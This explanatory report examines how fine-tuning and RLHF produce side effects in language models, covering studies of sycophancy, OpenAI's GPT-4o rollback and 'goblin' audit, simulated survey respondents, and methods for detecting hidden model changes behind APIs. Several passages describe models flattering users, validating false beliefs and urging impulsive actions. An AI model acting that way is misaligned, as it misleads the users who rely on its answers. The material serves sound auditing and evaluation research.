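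The effect on trained models was mixed. Biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed. When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, agreement with users' wrong answers and repetition of their mistakes became less common. This fits the rule from the first section that a reward's effect depends on which traits occur together in the starting model's answers.

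Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, labeled each user's claim in three human preference datasets as valid or invalid. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often people preferred the less agreeable one.

| Type of claim | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Arena | Community Alignment |
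|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries and aims to represent diverse values. The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That describes the Anthropic data reasonably well, but in the main results, Arena's preference for agreement is strongest for invalid moral claims. Training on Arena votes could therefore encourage sycophancy about personal matters even if the other two datasets would not.

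All of these results come from existing data, in which agreeable answers may have other appealing qualities that the labels do not record. The researchers also did not train models on the three datasets to compare the results.

### Training a model on one trait

The strongest evidence about cause comes from changing the training and observing what else changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this for warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing the facts. They used SFT to train five models on the rewritten replies: Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All five had already been through post-training, so the comparison isolates the added warmth.

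| Test or condition | Increase in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 |
| Disinformation (conspiracy theories) | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 |
| Average, adjusted for model and test | 7.43 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

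These increases are large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%, but the averages are well below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was already about 7 points when users didn't state one, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect extra sycophancy.

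Several checks address other explanations:

- **General damage to the model.** Scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed about the same, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.
- **Shorter answers.** Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals. Adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
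- **Any fine-tuning at all.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold replies, meaning direct, concise and unemotional ones. Changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and they made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the 2025 version of the study, made the cold control more convincing by removing the warmth from the warm replies to produce the cold ones. Any factual mistakes that GPT-4o had introduced in the first rewriting would probably have remained, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the warm models' errors. The control is weaker for GPT-4o itself, since training its cold version required a lower learning rate.

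The warmth trained here went beyond a friendly tone, because the rewriting instructions also asked for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, which are close to agreement. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, one warm model apologised for a mix-up, told the user they were right and named John Swinney. The correct answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded. The experiment can't show whether a model trained to be friendly without validating the user would make the same errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies that disagree warmly, as a skilled therapist might, but did not test this.

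Telling three of the original models to be warm, with no further training, also increased errors, so part of the association between warmth and error may have existed before the warmth training. The effect was smaller and less consistent than the effect of that training.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with reinforcement learning. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or empathy, Claude Opus wrote two sets of instructions for an automated judge, one emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on each judge's scores for 1,000 steps. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages when the judge rewarded the value, 36.9% when it rewarded the opposite, and 37.9% when the judge was neutral. The rate was higher for the value than for its opposite in all 20 cases, and the average gap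 grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000.

The researchers had picked those values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy, while 20 randomly chosen values gave gaps in both directions. Some of the instructions also came close to requesting sycophancy, such as those for social harmony, which favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The experiment shows that such wording can affect a model, but not how often developers write it by accident.

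Training models on a single trait can prove that the data or reward for that trait is enough to produce a side effect in those models. A commercial assistant may show the same behaviour for other reasons, so attributing it to the same cause requires evidence from the assistant's own training.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Usually only the developer has the evidence needed to trace a change in style to the training that caused it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) examines an update to GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

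The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

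For example, suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and each of two changes adds 0.6 points to the flattering answer's score. With either change alone, the flattering answer is still 0.4 points behind, and training makes it less common. With both, it is 0.2 points ahead, and at β = 0.1 ideal RLHF training would multiply its odds by 7.4. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

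The restored version gave more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the sycophancy, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one change removed at a time, and it has not published such a test. OpenAI appropriately calls its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's standard tests did not detect the problem. The update did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

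An audit also has to consider causes outside training. OpenAI saw memory of earlier conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The users were synthetic, so these figures don't estimate how often this happens in real use, but they show that a model can become more sycophantic without any change to its weights.

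### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

A year after the rollback, OpenAI published a more detailed audit of a much less serious habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. ChatGPT used the words mainly in metaphors. The increase became hard to ignore with GPT-5.4.

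The first clue was that "goblin" appeared mostly in responses using ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. These made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of mentions of the word, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. This ruled out an internet fashion affecting all responses evenly, but the system prompt alone could have caused the concentration.

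OpenAI then looked at answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared the rewards for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for answers containing neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

The developers had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increases could still be very different. If mentions doubled in both cases, they might go from 78 to 156 per 10,000 responses with the Nerdy prompt and from 1 to 2 per 10,000 without it. The habit can spread to responses without the prompt because the model uses the same weights for all prompts.

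Reusing the model's answers as training data probably spread the habit further. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. A search of its SFT data found many examples with the two words, as well as unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a word count alone would have wrongly flagged them.

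OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered the words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding assistant.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the goblin mentions is strong because it covers several steps, from the reward scores to the spread during training to the later data, but it falls short of an experiment. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. Scoring matched answers that differ only in the metaphor would separate the two. The 76.2% figure also gives only the direction of the effect in each dataset, not its size. The most direct test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward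 and count how often the model mentions goblins, but OpenAI has not published such a test.

The audit compared large groups of answers and didn't attempt the much harder task of identifying which ones taught the model the habit. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used reinforcement learning to plant a behaviour with a known source in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, then tested methods for tracing it. A control ranked training steps only by the size of their updates to the model's weights, with no information about the behaviour. It found the responsible steps at more than four times the rate expected by chance, and in two of three training runs it did at least as well as the best method designed for the purpose. A tracing method can therefore appear to work because it picks out large updates, so researchers need to compare its results with this control before they attribute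 the behaviour to particular training examples.

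## Judging a model from its outputs alone

Most people who use or study a commercial assistant can see only its outputs, and its provider can change it without telling them. Fine-tuning makes it harder to infer from the answers whether they are correct, what the model has learned, or what people in general would say. Repeated testing can still detect changes, but testers have to distinguish a loss of accuracy from a change in how the model tends to answer.

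### Inferring correctness and knowledge

A confident, well-organised answer is only weak evidence of a correct one, since tuned models are often confident when they are wrong and RLHF can make their errors more convincing. Written reasoning helps only if a reader can check the steps. In one example from 2023, GPT-4 was asked whether 19,997 is prime. It listed the primes up to 139 as possible divisors, stated that none of them divides 19,997, and correctly concluded that the number is prime, but it showed none of the divisions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) treats these steps as correct reasoning. In their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say the model only pretended to check. Asking for the remainder of each division would give the reader something to verify.

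Agreement among repeated answers is also a poorer guide to correctness after tuning, because a tuned model often repeats the same error. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested how well recent GPT and Claude models could estimate people's answers to 961 survey questions. The errors from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, and averaging the runs was only 1% to 3% better than using the better one.

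A single chat answer is weak evidence of what a model knows. A model that answers wrongly may answer correctly when the question is reworded or asked again, or when it has time to reason. It may also behave differently with reasoning on than with reasoning off, so a test in one setting does not show how it will behave in the other. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on sound advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew.

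### Using a model in place of survey respondents

Some market research companies now offer panels of simulated respondents, in which a model is given descriptions of thousands of people and answers a questionnaire as each one. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that such panels can match human averages, but with too little variation between answers. Tuned models are a doubtful choice for this task because even those that can describe a distribution often fail to sample from it.

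Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, tested the method on musical tastes. For each of 9,249 people in a 2012 US survey, they gave three tuned models the person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and type of residence. The models predicted which of 17 genres that person liked. Each person had 60 simulated counterparts, 554,940 in total.

| | Real people | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
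|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of genres liked | 24% | 46% | 46% | 40% |
| Liked classic rock | 51% | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Liked gospel | 26% | 86% | 89% | 76% |
| Liked hip-hop | 19% | 18% | 19% | 24% |
| Liked reggae | 16% | 7% | 14% | 11% |

The simulated people liked far too many genres, and they agreed almost unanimously on classic rock, which divided real people evenly. The associations between genres were also wrong. Ma and colleagues measured the association for each pair on a scale from 0 to 1. For blues and classic rock, it was 0.40 among real people and 0.04 among simulated ones. For hip-hop and bluegrass, it was 0.07 and 0.61. The average association was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.26 and 0.25, so checking only the average would have missed these errors.

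The simulated responses often exaggerated real differences between social groups. In the survey, women were about 8 percentage points more likely to like pop music than otherwise similar men. Among the simulated respondents, the gap was about 41 points.

Ma and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may make models too ready to say they like things, but they tested no base models. The training text is another possible cause, because it often describes opera as elite and hip-hop as young and contains much less information about what ordinary people listen to.

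*SimBench* (2025) compares how well base and tuned models predict people's answers to questions. Tuned models did better where most people agree, by up to 40 points on the benchmark's scale, while base models did better where opinion is divided. The study measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers split evenly. Tuned models did better below about 0.8 and base models did better above it. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%.

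A model can estimate the percentages directly instead of imitating people one at a time. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) draws this distinction when comparing base and tuned models. The estimates are not very precise either. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, estimates from current GPT and Claude models were about as precise as a poll of 10 to 23 real respondents. A poll of 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. Averaging the answers of 16 simulated individuals brought no consistent improvement.

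*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on earlier survey data can make simulated answers vary more. But statistical tests still distinguished the simulated answers from real ones on at least 21 of 22 questions, compared with 20 for the model without fine-tuning.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's drift

In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen and colleagues compared the versions that OpenAI released in March and June of that year and found large drops on several tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the scores were evidence of changed behaviour but not of lost ability. The first version of the study had counted code as a failure if the model put any other text around it, and had tested whether the models could recognise primes using only primes. A revised version from October 2023 corrects both flaws and uses 50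 programming problems, 500 primes and 500 composite numbers.

| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed without the extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Primes identified correctly | 98% | 2% |
| Composites identified correctly | 70% | 99.8% |

The June version put markdown code markers around its programs, although the prompt asked for code only, and the testing site rejected the programs as a result. With the markers removed, they passed more often than the March version's. The test had only 50 problems, so this gain could be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that the model had become worse at programming. The markers still mattered to anyone whose software ran the code directly. A GPT user quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* complained that unannounced changes can make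 an application built on the model malfunction.

On the number questions, the June version called almost everything composite. Its overall accuracy was 51%, about what guessing would give, down from 84% in March. But the March version may not have been testing for primes either. Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 500 composite numbers with no factors below 30, and it almost always called them prime.

These two results for March are compatible. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on their test, the same as the March version. The 84% is therefore weak evidence of any ability to test for primes, though the match does not prove that the model relied on the last digit.

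The change in how the model followed instructions is better evidence of drift. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, yet the model's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the short answers. Working through the steps had improved accuracy in March, when the model scored only 60% without the instruction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model's abilities come from pretraining and should stay largely the same when a developer fine-tunes it again. That was a reasonable assumption in 2023. It is less safe now that post-training can include millions of worked solutions and long runs of reinforcement learning, so a fall in a current model's score could reflect a real loss of ability. Testing the old and new versions with several prompts and answer formats would help show whether it does.

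### Detecting a change behind an interface

Providers can alter a model without changing its name, and sometimes do so by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and proposes a test based on the first token of each answer. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of the text, such as length. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The table summarises the three methods. Power is the chance of detecting a real change.

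| | Text features | Rank test | First tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Kolmogorov–Smirnov: largest gap between two cumulative distributions | Cramér–von Mises: how far ranks depart from an even spread | Average total variation distance |
| Answers from the service | 11,000 or 22,000 in each of two samples | 100, one per prompt | 250 at the start, then 15 per check |
| Performance | Word count detected a 3-point change in the mix of two models 97% of the time with 11,000 texts, and a 2-point change 84% of the time with 22,000 | Average power of 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit copies, 0.05–0.13 for 8-bit copies and 0.86–0.90 for hidden jailbreak prompts | AUROC of 0.90, with no power given at a fixed false-alarm rate |

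As an example of the text-feature method, suppose 60% of a model's old answers and 45% of its new ones have at most 200 words. The gap at 200 words is 15 points, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest such gap at any length. Dima and colleagues used large samples to catch updates that take effect while the texts are still being collected. If the largest gap between two models is 60 points, replacing 3% of one model's texts with the other's produces a gap of only 1.8 points, which is roughly the smallest that is significant at the 5% level with 11,000 texts per sample. A complete switch between the same two models would be detectable with a few dozen texts.

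The detection rates for this method probably separate small changes from large ones too sharply. Two fresh samples from an unchanged model should trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time, but here even a 1-point change in the mix never triggered an alarm. The paired samples probably shared most of their texts, which removes much of the random variation a real user would face.

Detecting a change in a model's outputs also does not show what caused it. In another test, Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3's system prompt calling the model either the saddest or the happiest ever, and told the model to ignore that line. The average sentiment of its book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad line and to 0.48 with the happy one.

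Many companies host open-weight models, and the rank test checks whether a hosted model matches a trusted local copy. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from the local copy. The auditor scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the local copy, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones. Every rank is equally likely if the two models are identical, so they differ if too many of the service's answers rank near one end.

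Zhu and colleagues tested the method on providers that secretly send some requests to an altered model, and averaged its power over every share of altered requests from 0% to 100%. The altered models included 4-bit and 8-bit copies, which store the weights with less precision to save money. The test's power against 8-bit copies was 0.05, no better than its false-alarm rate, so it can hardly detect them. It did better on two companies that host Llama 3.2 3B, where it found a difference in 96% and 99% of trials, compared with 9% for a trusted copy on different hardware. A rival test that compares characters flagged one Mistral service in every trial, mainly because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space cut the rate to 21%.

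Chauvin and colleagues' method needs no trusted copy, so it can also monitor closed models. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives the same first token in response to a given prompt, but for some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied and either may appear. A tiny change in the model can break the tie. The researchers find such prompts by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different first tokens.

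Suppose an unchanged model outputs each of two tokens half the time. Three samples will all match 25% of the time, so a check with one prompt would cause many false alarms. In a check with five prompts, the chance that all three samples match for every prompt is about 0.1%.

This method reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for the best existing black-box method at the same cost, about $2 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. Its AUROC was 0.87 even after a single step of fine-tuning. Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in 8 of 53 commercial services. One of these changes matched a public notice that the host had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different model twice the size.

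About a quarter of the services searched had no suitable prompts, and the method fails if a service hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then invisible. It is also so sensitive that it may flag a change too small to matter. It is best used as a cheap way to decide when to run a fuller test.

### A monitoring procedure

A user or auditor who wants to know how a model's answers have changed can proceed as follows:

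1. Choose a fixed set of questions with known answers, and some open-ended prompts for measuring style. Include similar numbers of each kind of correct answer, such as primes and composites, so that a change in the model's default guess does not look like a change in ability. Keep the questions private so that they do not enter the training data.
2. Record the model's exact name, the date, the system prompt, the temperature and the reasoning setting. Turn off memory and web search. If reasoning is optional, test the model with and without it.
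3. Ask each question several times, in a new conversation each time. Run the full set twice before any update to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
4. Save the full text. Record separately whether the model attempted the question, whether the answer is correct in any format, whether it follows the requested format, and features of style such as length, lists and hedges.
5. Repeat the test after every announced update and at regular intervals in between. Compare the results question by question.

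Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions in March and June, and about 27% of its answers changed. They also ran each version twice. The two runs disagreed on only 2.8% of the questions in March and 7.0% in June, so most of the change between versions was not random.

Recording correctness, format and default answers separately would have prevented much of the argument over GPT-4. The records would have shown that its code was at least as good but in the wrong format, and that its default answer had switched from "prime" to "composite". A single score can also hide a real change. In a preliminary run reported in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the overall score over seven traits did not change, although two of the traits had clearly shifted.

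If a language model scores the answers, the same version should score those from both periods. Kaplan argues that most of its biases then cancel out, unless the judge cannot detect that kind of change. If only a newer judge is available, it should rescore the old answers, which is one reason to save their full text.

### How many answers it takes to notice a new habit

A habit that appears in many answers is easy to track, but a rare one takes far more data. The number of answers needed from each period is approximately

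n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers with the feature before and after the update. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power.

Suppose a word appears in 0.2% of answers before an update and 0.55% after it, the same 175% rise that OpenAI found for "goblin". The formula gives a sample size of about 4,800 answers per period, and the word would appear in about 10 of them before the update and 26 after it. Someone who gets 20 answers a day would need eight months to collect that many from each period. In one month, they would see the word about once before the update and three times after it, which could easily be chance. One user is therefore very unlikely to notice the change, while a provider that serves a million answers a day collects 4,800 in about seven minutes.

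Common features need much smaller samples. Detecting a rise in bulleted lists from 20% to 30% of answers takes about 290 answers per period.

These figures hold only if the answers are independent, so many different prompts are better than many repeats of a few. The user must also have chosen the feature in advance, because checking more words produces more false alarms. With 20 unrelated words, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% by 20 corrects for this, but it raises the number of answers needed in the example from 4,800 to about 9,100.

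A test that finds no change may have missed one. If a word never appears in 1,000 independent answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so a finding of no change should include the largest change the test could have missed.
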